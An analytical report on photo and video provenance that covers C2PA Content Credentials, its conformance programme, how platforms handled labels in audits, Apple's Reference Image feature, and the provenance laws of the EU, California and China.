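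Young and colleagues propose linking a signed record to an invisible watermark, so that a validator can recover the record if a website strips it. They would show the public only results that deserve high confidence by default, or at least mark weaker ones clearly, and give forensic investigators access to the rest. They consider fingerprints too unreliable for public verdicts but useful to an investigator who examines a picture by hand. Limiting public results this way would make the badge more accurate but could reduce the number of authentic pictures that carry one, because Young and colleagues doubt that conventional offline cameras, which produce many professional photographs, can provide high-confidence results at all.

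Microsoft's report is more favourable to the conformance programme, saying that it "now defines and enforces security levels". That is hard to reconcile with Golaszewski and colleagues' account of self-reported compliance. C2PA has defined the levels, but enforcement is more doubtful while it relies on applicants to describe their products correctly. In the Microsoft report, Young and colleagues also urge C2PA to ensure that certificates reflect a device's real security, to update trust lists after incidents, and to promote constant attempts to break its own products. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so these recommendations suggest that even a co-founder's staff think C2PA does not yet do these things well enough.

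*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), another outside review, written for the World Privacy Forum, examined C2PA's trust model but not the conformance programme, which had only just opened. Golaszewski and colleagues' paper is therefore the main independent assessment of the programme, and it covers the first version.

### What a careless signer stands to lose

C2PA can remove a product or a certificate authority from its lists, and a company that loses its place can't get new certificates from a listed authority. This is in theory the same penalty that browser makers imposed on Entrust and Symantec, but it is much weaker in practice. People can still view a photograph that has lost its trusted status, and a checker may label it "valid" instead of "trusted". If the checker ignores revoked certificates, even the label may not change.

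A camera maker that lost its listing could also keep selling cameras, since most people choose one for its lenses, speed and price. It would lose more if news agencies or insurers refused pictures taken with its cameras. Nikon's response suggests that reputation gives companies some incentive to act. The company suspended a new service within about a day of confirming the flaw and invalidated all of the service's certificates, despite the embarrassment and the inconvenience to customers. A less well-known app developer might have kept quiet, and viewers would have had no simple way to find out.

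So far, outsiders have found the most serious known problems, Horshack as a customer and Golaszewski's team as researchers. Browser makers could act on an outsider's report about eMudhra the same day, but nobody can make every photo app and social network respond to a report about a camera. A fake that only its maker knows about is also harder to find than a weak key, because its signature looks like any other.

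The programme opened only in June 2025. TRUSTe's seals and issuer-paid bond ratings were sold for years before their worst failures came to light. The lack of a major scandal among C2PA's listed products is therefore weak evidence that they are sound. C2PA has also not yet faced a case like Symantec's, in which it would have to remove a company whose signatures are on a large share of the world's signed pictures. If that company had a seat on the Steering Committee, its partners and competitors there would have to decide whether to punish it.

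## Voluntary take-up of Content Credentials by cameras, platforms and viewers

C2PA's programme can verify a picture only if the picture still carries its Content Credentials when someone views it. Supporters of a voluntary market expect demand to ensure that it does. The fairest test of this prediction is what companies and viewers did before 2 August 2026, when California's AI Transparency Act and new parts of the European Union's AI Act took effect. Anything companies did after that date may have been a response to the law as much as to customer demand.

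Companies faced legal pressure even in the earlier years, because legislators had passed both laws well before either applied. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), technology companies had also presented their labelling plans to regulators who wanted safeguards on AI. Some firms probably acted sooner because a duty was coming, while others may have waited to learn what it would require.

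### Cameras, phones and editing tools

Google's Pixel 10, which went on sale in 2025, attaches signed Content Credentials to every JPEG photograph its camera app takes, without the owner having to switch anything on. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains how Google dealt with two common objections to signing. The phone uses each key for only one picture, so nobody can link a person's anonymous photographs to their public ones by comparing keys. It also keeps a protected clock, so it can time-stamp pictures offline as long as the phone has stayed on since it last set the clock online.

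In May 2026 Google announced that it would extend signing to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 (TechSpot, *Google is making AI images easier to create*, 2026). Pixels are a small share of the world's phones, but signing reaches all their owners because it is a default setting. Nikon's service for the Z6 III, by contrast, signed pictures only for photographers who had registered for a certificate.

Professional video cameras got Content Credentials later than still cameras. Sony's PXW-Z300, released in 2025, was the first camcorder to support the standard, and Sony has since added video signing to some of its mirrorless and cinema cameras. 小寺 (Kodera, 2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, a column for the Japanese site ITmedia, points out that a broadcaster still cannot shoot all its news on such cameras. Adobe Premiere can handle signed video, but the specialised programs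 many newsrooms use to edit footage cannot.

If a picture already has a Content Credentials record, the Google Photos mobile app adds each new edit to it. If it has none, the app starts one only when the user edits the picture with AI, according to Google's help page. A snapshot from an older phone therefore stays unsigned if its owner brightens it by hand, but gains a signed record if the owner uses AI to erase a stranger from the background. Use of the standard can grow this way without any increase in the share of authentic pictures that carry a record.

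### Platforms before August 2026

In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that its Content Credentials named OpenAI and disclosed the use of AI. Reporters then posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to open. One clip cannot establish a failure rate, but the result leaves little doubt that platforms normally removed credentials at the time.

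A platform can also read a record, use it to decide on a label, and then discard it. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. If a platform adds a label but discards the record, viewers have to trust the label because they can no longer check the signature.

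In a larger test of labelling in autumn 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such material. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own AI tools.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit using more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since the first audit.

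Incompatible choices explain many of these failures. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news, compared the audit's results with the metadata in the files. OpenAI and Google both declared AI content in a C2PA manifest, but they used different versions of the standard, and Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's. Meta instead used an older IPTC field in the file's ordinary metadata. LinkedIn read C2PA manifests but not that field, and Instagram appeared to do the reverse. Labelling worked when the tool and the platform used compatible metadata, as when LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's tools.

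Meta sits on C2PA's Steering Committee. Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* says the company uses Content Credentials to help label AI images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. This appears to conflict with IPTC's finding about Instagram, although Meta may have changed its systems in between. Either way, Meta's seat on the committee did not reliably indicate what users would see.

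The audits covered AI-generated content, so they do not measure how platforms treat a signed photograph of a real event. They do test whether platforms kept a simpler promise to label AI-generated content, since the makers of the AI tools had already marked most of the files. Supporters of voluntary labelling can point to TikTok, which had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated by July 2026, according to C2PA (2026). That total combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' own labels, and C2PA does not break it down.

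YouTube was early to label authentic footage. Since October 2024, it has been able to mark a video "Captured with a camera" if the camera and editing software preserved a suitable record. PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) notes that the label appears in the expanded description, where YouTube also put its notice about the Sora clip.

The table lists what the main products did before the laws took effect.

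| Product | Handling of records before August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | Signed every JPEG from its camera app by default |
| Nikon Z6 III | Signed for registered photographers until Nikon suspended the service in September 2025 |
| Sony PXW-Z300 and some other models | Could sign video |
| Adobe Premiere | Supported signed video |
| Google Photos | Extended existing records; started new ones after AI edits; displayed them in its mobile apps |
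| YouTube | Could show a camera label in the expanded description |
| LinkedIn | Read C2PA records to label AI content |
| Pinterest | Read IPTC metadata and the simpler C2PA records |
| TikTok | Combined C2PA records with other methods to label AI content |
| Instagram | Appeared to read IPTC metadata but not C2PA records |

### Platforms since August 2026

Not all companies complied with the laws immediately. One requirement is that companies that make AI generators offer the public a tool for recognising the generators' output. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for such tools at thirteen large providers and found no dedicated one at seven. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

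Instagram has since changed more than any other large platform. In May 2026 Meta was planning to recognise photos and videos from Pixel phones and label them as camera-captured, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had argued that AI fakes would become harder to spot and that it would be "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media" (Engadget, *Instagram chief*). Instagram now has a "Captured with a camera" label, which a picture can keep after minor edits, according to AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026).

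On 2 December 2026 Instagram also announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI images and videos that it detects without a label. It already required users to label them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, warns that stricter enforcement could mean more false positives, and Instagram admits that its systems make mistakes. An EU deadline for AI providers to make their output detectable fell on the same day, so the announcement is poor evidence of what Instagram would have done without a law.

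Creators who lose recommendations can lose much of their audience, just as Chrome's warnings could drive visitors away from unencrypted websites. But Chrome penalised sites for lacking a certificate, whereas Instagram penalises posts that its software classifies as undisclosed AI. A photographer who posts an unsigned picture of a real street therefore loses nothing if the software classifies it correctly.

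Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (September 2026) reported that Instagram was labelling real photographs as AI and letting synthetic ones through. Photographers who fear being mislabelled have a new reason to use a camera that signs its images, because a verified record could help to overturn the label. This could be a stronger motive than any price premium, though it would come from detection errors and from Instagram's decision to penalise images it labels as AI.

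X belonged to C2PA while it was still called Twitter, but left after Elon Musk bought it. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that in November 2026 X was testing automatic detection of AI-generated posts. X can use a detector to label fakes without help from camera makers or editing programs, but a detector cannot give a genuine picture lasting evidence of its origin.

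### One missing link wastes the others

A signature helps the public only if it survives from the camera to a person who looks at it. Suppose that half of all pictures come from cameras that sign, and half of those pass only through editing tools that preserve the record. Suppose too that 30% of the remaining pictures go to platforms that keep and display it, and that one viewer in ten takes a look. The share of pictures that a typical viewer actually checks is then

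0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0075, or 0.75%.

These numbers are invented, and the one for cameras is far higher than in present practice, but they illustrate why no single company can achieve much. If every remaining camera maker began to sign, the camera figure would rise to 1 and the result to 1.5%, a gain of less than one percentage point. If editing tools, platforms and viewers each took part 90% of the time, the same change by camera makers would raise the result from 36% to 73%, a gain nearly fifty times as large.

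Economists call this a network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. Such products can spread very fast once they are popular, but can stay unpopular for years before that. Everyone could benefit if camera makers and platforms adopted Content Credentials together, but each does better by waiting for the others. A camera maker has little to gain by signing pictures while platforms discard the records, and a platform has little reason to display records while few pictures have them.

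A firm that controls several links between camera and viewer has less reason to wait for others to adopt Content Credentials than most camera makers, which control only one. Google makes a phone, a photo editor, a browser and YouTube, so its spending on one product can benefit another. In May 2026 it added a check for Content Credentials to Gemini, its AI assistant, and promised the same for Search and Chrome. Apple also controls several links, and has built its own rival system.

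Google's own products still have gaps in their support for Content Credentials. The web version of Google Photos does not show them, and the help page lists support for versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the standard, although C2PA reached version 2.4 in April 2026. The app also cannot read records that an editing tool has stored online instead of in the file, so it may show no history for a picture even when another program could recover one.

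### How many pictures carry a record

Nobody has measured what share of the world's authentic pictures carries Content Credentials. Two counts from 2026 give a rough idea, but their samples differ so much that they are best read separately.

Uravation, a Japanese company that trains businesses to use AI, runs a free website where people can check whether an image is AI-generated. The site processed 31,734 checks between 16 September and 1 November 2026. Only 5.8% of the images, about 1,800, had C2PA data, and 87.3% had no record of AI generation, capture or editing, according to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026).

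People use such a site when they doubt a picture, so the sample probably contains far more AI images than an ordinary photo album or newspaper does. Many of the pictures may also have come from social networks that had already removed the records. Because AI generators attach Content Credentials to their output, some of the 5.8% are certainly not authentic, and the share of authentic images with a signed record could be well below 5.8%.

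In the same data, records identified many AI-made pictures that visual analysis would have missed. The site also scores each picture's appearance for signs of AI. Among pictures whose records stated that AI had made them, only 39.9% scored 70 or more, the level at which the site calls AI generation likely.

IPTC's count is lower. Its software fetches images from websites, most of them apparently run by news organisations, and checks them for manifests. By July 2026 it had analysed 6,845 images and found 15 with C2PA data, or 0.22%, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design program Canva two, so none carried a camera maker's signature.

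News sites usually resize and compress pictures before publishing them, which can destroy their Content Credentials. One of the 15 manifests no longer matched its image, which typically happens when a website's delivery service compresses a picture again. A news photographer may therefore have signed a picture that reached both IPTC's software and readers without its credentials. IPTC finished its count before the August laws and Uravation began afterwards, but their samples differ too much to infer any effect of the laws from the gap between 0.22% and 5.8%.

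### Why silence still looks innocent

Unravelling, the process by which buyers come to treat silence as bad news, needs much higher coverage than this. Suppose 10% of images are fake, no fake carries a signature, and a share *s* of real images does. Out of every 1,000 images, 100 are unsigned fakes and 900 × (1 − *s*) are unsigned real ones. The probability that an unsigned image is fake is therefore

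0.1 / [0.1 + 0.9(1 − *s*)].

With *s* at 5%, a viewer who notices that an image has no signature should raise their estimate that it is fake from 10% to 10.5%, which hardly justifies checking. The probability is 18% at 50% coverage and 53% at 90%. Coverage has to reach 89% before an unsigned image is more likely to be fake than real.

How suspicious a missing signature is depends on the share of real images that are still signed when they reach the viewer. In the chain above, half of the images were signed at the start, but only 7.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3) were still signed on arrival, so an unsigned image would be fake 10.7% of the time. A platform that strips records protects forgers from suspicion about as much as a camera that never signs.

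The photographer's reward for signing also rises with coverage, so the incentive is weakest when coverage is low and the system most needs new members. Suppose an editor will pay $300 for a picture known to be real and nothing for a fake. At 5% coverage, an unsigned picture is worth about $269 to an editor who understands the odds, so a signature adds $31. At 90% coverage, an unsigned picture is worth only $142, so a signature adds $158. If only a tenth of editors check, the average gain falls to about $3 at 5% coverage and $16 at 90%.

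Current labels may even lead viewers to trust unlabelled media. Lynch and Hanna cite research on the "implied truth effect", in which people wrongly assume that unlabelled content is real when platforms label only synthetic content. TikTok's 3 billion labels all mark AI, and Instagram's new penalty also concerns AI. Ball predicted that people would come to presume unverified footage artificial, but flagging only known fakes encourages them to presume it real. For this reason, Google wants to sort media by whether they come with verifiable evidence of how they were made. That approach is more logical, but a viewer who adopted it today would have to class nearly every authentic photograph as unproven.

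### What viewers notice and value

Seeing a record usually takes effort. In Google Photos, a user has to select a picture, open a menu, choose "About" and scroll down to "How this was made". That section shows whether the picture came from a camera, whether anyone edited it, and which company signed the information. In Gemini, the user must ask about a particular file to get a similar summary, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

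By May 2026, people had used Gemini 50 million times to check for SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google puts in AI output, according to a summary of Google's announcement on daily.dev. Google had by then watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, or about 2,000 for every check. This ratio is only a rough guide, because SynthID is a separate technology from Content Credentials and nobody needs to check a picture they made themselves, but it makes the one-in-ten figure in the chain above look optimistic.

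Viewers who are shown provenance information may not understand it. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Kevin Feng, Nick Ritchie and colleagues, including Adobe's Andy Parsons, had 595 people in the United States and Britain judge images and videos in a simulated social media feed, with and without provenance information. As its designers hoped, the information often made participants doubt deceptive media, especially when it showed that someone had combined several images.

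But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some participants disbelieved honest media because they confused the reliability of the record with the truth of the picture. A signed photograph can fail a check for innocent reasons, as the image from Arizona's Secretary of State did after its certificate expired. A careful publisher might reasonably worry that a broken record would damage an honest picture's credibility more than having no record. The experiment also showed participants the information, so it could not measure how many would have looked for it on their own.

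Advertising provides evidence of how people behave when they see a label. Rijo (2026), in *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study*, reports on voluntary disclosure rules from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade group. The rules cite a New York University study in which labelling an advertisement as AI-generated cut its click-through rate by 31.5%. It will be hard to get advertisers to follow voluntary rules if those who disclose lose clicks and rivals who say nothing do not.

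The result suggests that people respond to a label they notice, which offers some support for a premium on authentic media. It does not establish that premium, because the label warned people about AI and did not certify that anything was real. A viewer who assumes that unlabelled advertisements are genuine has no reason to prefer one with a camera's signature.

There is much more evidence of what people say they want than of what they will pay for. The Deloitte survey found wide support for AI labels, and Instagram defends its new policy by saying people have told it that transparency matters to them. Neither the Feng experiment nor the advertising result measured how much people would pay for provenance. Signing is built into the Pixel 10, so how much buyers value it cannot be inferred from the phone's sales. A better test would offer editors or readers the same news photographs with and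 without a verified record, at different prices, and see which they chose.

### Buyers who can insist

Demand is easiest to see where a firm uses a photograph, such as one of a car, a building or a damaged part, to decide whether to hand over money. Ibrahim, of Truepic, names lending, insurance underwriting, claims, warranties and product recalls as the earliest uses. Ibrahim reports that demand rose significantly over the year to May 2025, but gives no customer or sales figures.

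A hypothetical example shows why such a firm would pay. An insurer handles 10,000 small claims a year. If 1% are false and each false claim costs $2,000, it loses $200,000 a year. Verified photographs at $5 a claim would cost $50,000, so stopping a quarter of the false claims would cover the cost, even without counting any savings on inspectors' visits. Because the insurer chooses the app and checks the file itself, all four numbers in the chain are close to 1.

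Ibrahim was also in a group of experts, assembled by Tech Policy Press, that concluded that businesses that depend on trusted communications might be the most ready to adopt provenance. This view deserves some caution because it has a vendor predicting that its own customers will adopt first, but the reasoning is sound and the pattern fits the history of fire insurance. These uses add little to public coverage because the photographs go into private claims files.

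News organisations lose credibility if they publish a fake, and they can set conditions for the people who supply their pictures. Kodera reports that more of the still photographs broadcasters receive now carry C2PA data, and that these records are starting to be useful in practice. Sony's online storage service for media companies can display the data, and Sony and Reuters have demonstrated a way to send signed live footage to editors almost immediately.

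Getting that evidence to the audience is much harder. Broadcasters want a record that lasts from camera to screen, so their archives, video servers and encoders, and viewers' television sets, would all have to preserve it. Kodera recommends that newsrooms sign at capture with their organisation's identity, check what their publishing systems keep, measure how many records survive, and require C2PA support when they buy equipment. If enough large broadcasters put that requirement in their contracts, makers of editing software would have a commercial reason to support the standard, even without a law requiring it.

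Kodera uses wartime Ukraine's public broadcaster, which has had to contend with AI disinformation, to show how the purpose of C2PA is changing. People once hoped that signatures would help them spot fakes, but now that AI video can look flawless, it is more pressing to prove that genuine footage is genuine. The broadcaster benefits from signing even if nobody else signs, because a foreign newsroom can check whether a clip bearing its logo really came from it. However, it has public money to spend and a wartime reason to sign that few publishers share, so its example is better evidence that provenance is useful than that a market will pay for it.

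Bystanders with ordinary phones often film the first moments of an attack. No insurer or broadcaster has told them which app to use, and most of their phones cannot sign what they record, so journalists still have to verify those videos by hand.

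## Apple Reference Image: a phone maker certifying its own photographs

In September 2026 Apple began selling the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max with Apple Reference Image, a feature that keeps a signed copy of what the camera's sensor recorded. Apple designed the sensor, runs the servers that process the picture, signs the result and makes the app that displays it, whereas bond issuers and website owners had to get their certificates from someone else.

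### From sensor to finished picture

The photographer first has to switch the camera to Reference mode. The sensor restarts in a state that stops its own software from changing pixels, takes the picture, and signs the raw data before the rest of the phone receives it. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that each sensor generates its own keys at the factory and never releases the private key.

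Apple (2026) explains that the sensor signs its data before software processes it because an attacker who controls that software could otherwise substitute false pixels before the signing. But raw sensor data isn't a viewable picture, because software still has to work out the full colour of each pixel and correct for the lens. The phone therefore makes a "secure digital negative", which a server later develops. A separate security chip in the phone signs details that aren't available to the sensor, such as the digital zoom.

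Apple dates pictures using signed tokens from its time-stamp service rather than the phone's own clock. The phone gets a new token about every 15 minutes and keeps the latest one, which the sensor signs together with the picture. This shows that the picture was taken after Apple issued the token. After taking the picture, the phone requests a second time-stamp, which sets the latest possible time. A photographer who loses the signal at 9:00, takes a picture at noon and reconnects at 18:00 can prove only that the picture was taken within those nine hours. That would be enough to show that the picture isn't of last year's flood, but not whether a crowd gathered before or after a shooting at 15:00.

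The negative stays on the phone until the owner chooses to develop it. The phone then sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple says it designed so that nobody, including Apple, can see the data they process. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and security chip belong to the same phone, and produce a JPEG. Apple's signature on the JPEG combines two mathematical methods, one designed to withstand quantum computers.

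The owner can edit the ordinary photograph freely and compare it with the reference image in Apple's Photos app. Anyone erased from the photograph is still visible in the reference image. The phone deletes the negative after 30 days unless the owner saves it. Once the negative is deleted, nobody can repeat the check on the sensor's signature, so viewers have to trust that Apple's servers did it correctly.

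### Anonymity and revocation

Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, with no public credential for the photographer or the phone. Apple wants to keep outsiders from telling whether two images came from the same device. This matters to someone who photographs police violence anonymously and posts family pictures under their own name.

As a second defence against fakes, an AI model scores how closely each picture's raw data matches what Apple's sensors should physically produce. Apple can revoke a single image, or every image from a sensor whose pictures drift too far from the expected pattern. It says it can do this without viewing the images. Nikon could not be this selective when its Z6 III failed, so it invalidated every photographer's certificate.

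Apple keeps secret how the model works. Gregory finds this defensible, since publishing the details would help attackers, but points out that the model's score is probabilistic, while the signature check gives a yes or no. If a million honest photographers used the mode and the model wrongly rejected one sensor in 100,000, ten of them would lose the proof for all their reference images. They would have trouble contesting a score that nobody outside Apple can examine.

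InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers on Hacker News and Reddit also object that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Revoking all of a sensor's pictures presumably requires some way of linking them, even if outsiders can't use it. Apple (2026) has published an independent auditor's report on its controls for setting up the servers, but the report covers the year to April 2026, before the feature launched, and doesn't deal with the sensors or the fraud scores.

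### Apple's criticisms of C2PA

Apple argues that systems based on C2PA's standard attach provenance after capture, that a failure anywhere in the editing chain can mislead viewers, and that a provenance record can tie a picture to a particular device or person. C2PA does not appear to have replied publicly, but part of Apple's criticism does not apply to some products that use the standard.

A signature added "after capture" can still be added almost immediately. Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* describes cameras that add a C2PA signature and depth data the moment the photographer presses the shutter. Apple's stronger point is that software can still alter the picture after it leaves the sensor and before it is signed, and Nikon's failure supports the general concern.

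Apple is also right about the editing chain, but it avoids the problem by certifying no edits. Newspapers routinely crop and resize pictures, and Apple's signature doesn't cover the version they print. A reader would need to see the reference image and compare the two by eye, whereas Content Credentials can list the changes. A photographer who blurs a protester's face for the protester's safety cannot publish the reference image without revealing the face.

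The privacy criticism applies to some C2PA products more than others. C2PA's requirements for its standard include privacy and human rights, and the core specification leaves out people's identities. The Pixel 10's single-use keys also stop outsiders from linking photographs to each other, whereas Nikon issued its certificates to registered photographers.

### Sam Gregory's assessment

Sam Gregory works at the human rights group WITNESS, which began building tools for trustworthy photographs and video about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. Gregory also worked on C2PA's guiding principles and its study of possible harms. Apple briefed Gregory before the launch, and Gregory discloses that some of the analysis draws on that briefing. Gregory's ties to C2PA, the rival standard, make the praise more persuasive, but parts of the description depend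 on what Apple said.

Gregory calls the system "a serious piece of engineering" and considers it the most reliable method yet for showing that a photograph depicts what was in front of the camera. Gregory also credits Apple for keeping trust in an image separate from the photographer's identity, and for being able to respond if the system fails.

Apple's technical account doesn't specify whether the fraud check looks for photographs of screens. If the check doesn't, a photograph of an AI-generated picture on a sharp monitor could get a valid signature with an accurate time. The image would meet Apple's description of "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor", yet could deceive viewers. The developers quoted by InfoQ raised the same problem. Gregory notes that specialist camera apps have screened for this trick for some time, and Sony's depth data addresses it directly. At launch, TechSpot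 said that how well Apple's feature would hold up in real use was untested.

### When the certifier sells the camera

Apple has announced no separate charge for reference images, so buyers pay for the feature through the price of the phone, which starts at $1,199. Notebookcheck reports that this is $100 more than the previous model but does not attribute the increase to Reference Image.

Apple has less reason to be lenient than a rating agency had with a large bank. It earns nothing extra by passing a doubtful photograph, and no photographer is a big enough customer to sway it by threatening to leave. It also has one of the world's most valuable brands to protect.

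If Apple learned that a flaw affected millions of sensors, it would be tempted to repair the flaw quietly to avoid the public embarrassment of mass revocations, and it would make that choice alone. Chrome can stop trusting a careless certificate authority, but no outside body can remove Apple from Apple's own Photos app. This is the usual objection to letting manufacturers certify themselves.

Outsiders can still buy an iPhone and attack it, as Adam Horshack did with a Nikon. Apple's fame makes it an attractive target, so a way to make the sensor sign a fake would probably become public eventually. Mistakes in the fraud scores would be much harder to discover, because outsiders see neither the model nor most of the pictures it scores.

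### Two systems for the same photograph

Before the launch, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* and Cult of Mac examined a test version of Apple's software and concluded that Reference Image did not use C2PA. PhotoWorkout warned of a "walled-off authentication silo", since Leica, Sony, Nikon, Canon and Google had adopted the open standard. When Apple (2026) announced the phones, it offered ways for other companies' apps to display reference images, but only on its own phone, tablet and computer operating systems. It did not announce support for C2PA, so a C2PA checker would presumably find no Content Credentials in a reference image. According to Gregory, Apple promises that other companies' viewing software will come in future.

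This division weakens the network effect that voluntary adoption depends on. A social network that wants to recognise authentic photographs must now support two systems, and its users must learn two kinds of proof. Ibrahim, of Truepic, argued before Apple's launch that an open standard any organisation could adopt was "the best option for transparency at internet scale". Truepic sells services based on that standard, but the argument is sound with regard to coverage. A closed system has an advantage in accuracy, because Apple controls every step from the sensor to the viewer and can fix a flaw without waiting for dozens of manufacturers to agree.

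Apple also gains commercially if newsrooms need its devices to check pictures, although it hasn't given this as a reason for its design. It is willing to share a standard for AI-generated content, and plans to add Google's SynthID watermark to most images that people edit with its AI tools.

A newspaper could check a reference image on a Mac, prepare the picture for publication, and sign the published version with its own Content Credentials. Readers without an Apple device could then check those credentials, but they would be relying on the newspaper's word that the original had passed.

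### Evidence of demand

Apple launched the feature before any legal requirement on phone makers took effect, but after California had passed a rule for cameras and phones that applies from 2028. The timing can't show whether Apple was responding to customers, preparing for the law, or both. Apple's announcement gives no legal reason for building the feature, and describes the company's tools for checking images as "vital for photojournalists, photographers, and everyday viewers".

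Apple executives expressed concern about altered photographs in 2024, before California passed a law covering cameras. PetaPixel's *Apple Wants to Keep Smartphone Photos True to Real Life* (2024) quotes Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, as wanting to provide "accurate information, not fantasy". He described "a lot of debate internally" over whether to make it easy to erase objects from a picture. PetaPixel's *If You Care About Photography, Apple’s Approach Should Have You Cheering* (2024) reports that Jon McCormack, who leads Apple's camera software, defined a photograph as a celebration of "something that really, actually happened". These remarks are modest evidence that Apple had motives besides compliance. They concerned editing tools, not signatures, and they also helped to distinguish iPhones from rival phones.

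Apple has since gone further into AI editing. *Apple’s Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers* describes new tools that generate pixels to extend a picture beyond its frame or change its perspective. Offering proof of the original may make these tools easier to defend, though Apple has not said this was its purpose.

Gregory's history is less encouraging about demand. By 2014, WITNESS and its partners were already arguing for an "eyewitness mode" on every camera, and they spoke to Apple in about 2016 or 2017. Gregory says they were "too early". Activists and journalists had wanted the feature for a decade, but their demand was evidently not enough to get it into the iPhone before AI fakes became common.

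Apple must expect some benefit from the feature, but phone sales can't be used to measure it because the same phones also have a better lens, a faster chip and a longer-lasting battery. 9to5Mac's *Apple authenticating iPhone photos is just the start* predicted that few iPhone users would need it. Hany Farid, an expert on faked images, told Axios (*Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage*, 2026) that adoption would take time because people must buy new hardware and then choose to use the mode. He still considered Apple's entry symbolically significant and thought it could encourage further work. Apple does not appear to have published any usage figures.

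Reference mode works only with the main camera on two expensive models. If those phones took 5% of the world's photographs, and their owners used the mode for one picture in a hundred, it would cover one photograph in 2,000. Someone who expects to need proof can turn it on, but a bystander caught in an attack probably won't think of it.

Apple also withheld the feature from China at launch, citing "regulatory requirements" that it did not describe. In the European Union, people could develop and view reference images but could not capture them on the new phones. MacTechNews' *Echtheitsbeweis bei Fotos* noted that Apple gave no reason for the European limit. Three months earlier, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple had blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act for the absence of its new voice assistant. It has not publicly blamed the act for the limit on Reference Image, so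 that limit is not evidence that regulation kept proof of authenticity off the market.

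## Provenance laws in the European Union, California and China

California will require phone and camera makers to record the origin of real photographs by default from 2028. The European Union and China have no such rule. Their provenance laws mainly cover AI-generated content, as do the parts of California's laws that are already in force.

*California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the state's plan as three steps: label AI output "fake", label much real content "real", and display the labels prominently online. China requires labels on AI output and requires platforms to display them. The EU requires AI companies to mark their output and professional users to disclose deepfakes. Of the three, only California has legislated to label real recordings.

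| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI generators | Mark output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Professional users of AI | Disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Same |
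| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of AI generators | Embed a hidden label and offer a free checking tool | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new violation |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large platforms | Detect, display and keep provenance records | 1 January 2027 | Same |
| California AI Transparency Act | Sites that host AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a generator that adds no label | 1 January 2027 | $5,000 per violation |
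| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Record the origin of recordings by default | 1 January 2028 | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new violation |
| China's labelling measures | Providers of AI generators | Add visible and hidden labels | 1 September 2025 | Set by other laws |
| China's labelling measures | Platforms | Check uploads and label AI content | 1 September 2025 | Set by other laws |

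### The EU's rules for AI output

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating images, video, audio or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, though providers may take costs into account. Tools that only assist standard editing are exempt. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

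Days before these duties began, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus package. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, explains that the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged. According to ComplianceHub, generators already on the market were given until 2 December 2026 to mark their output, while newer ones had to do so from launch.

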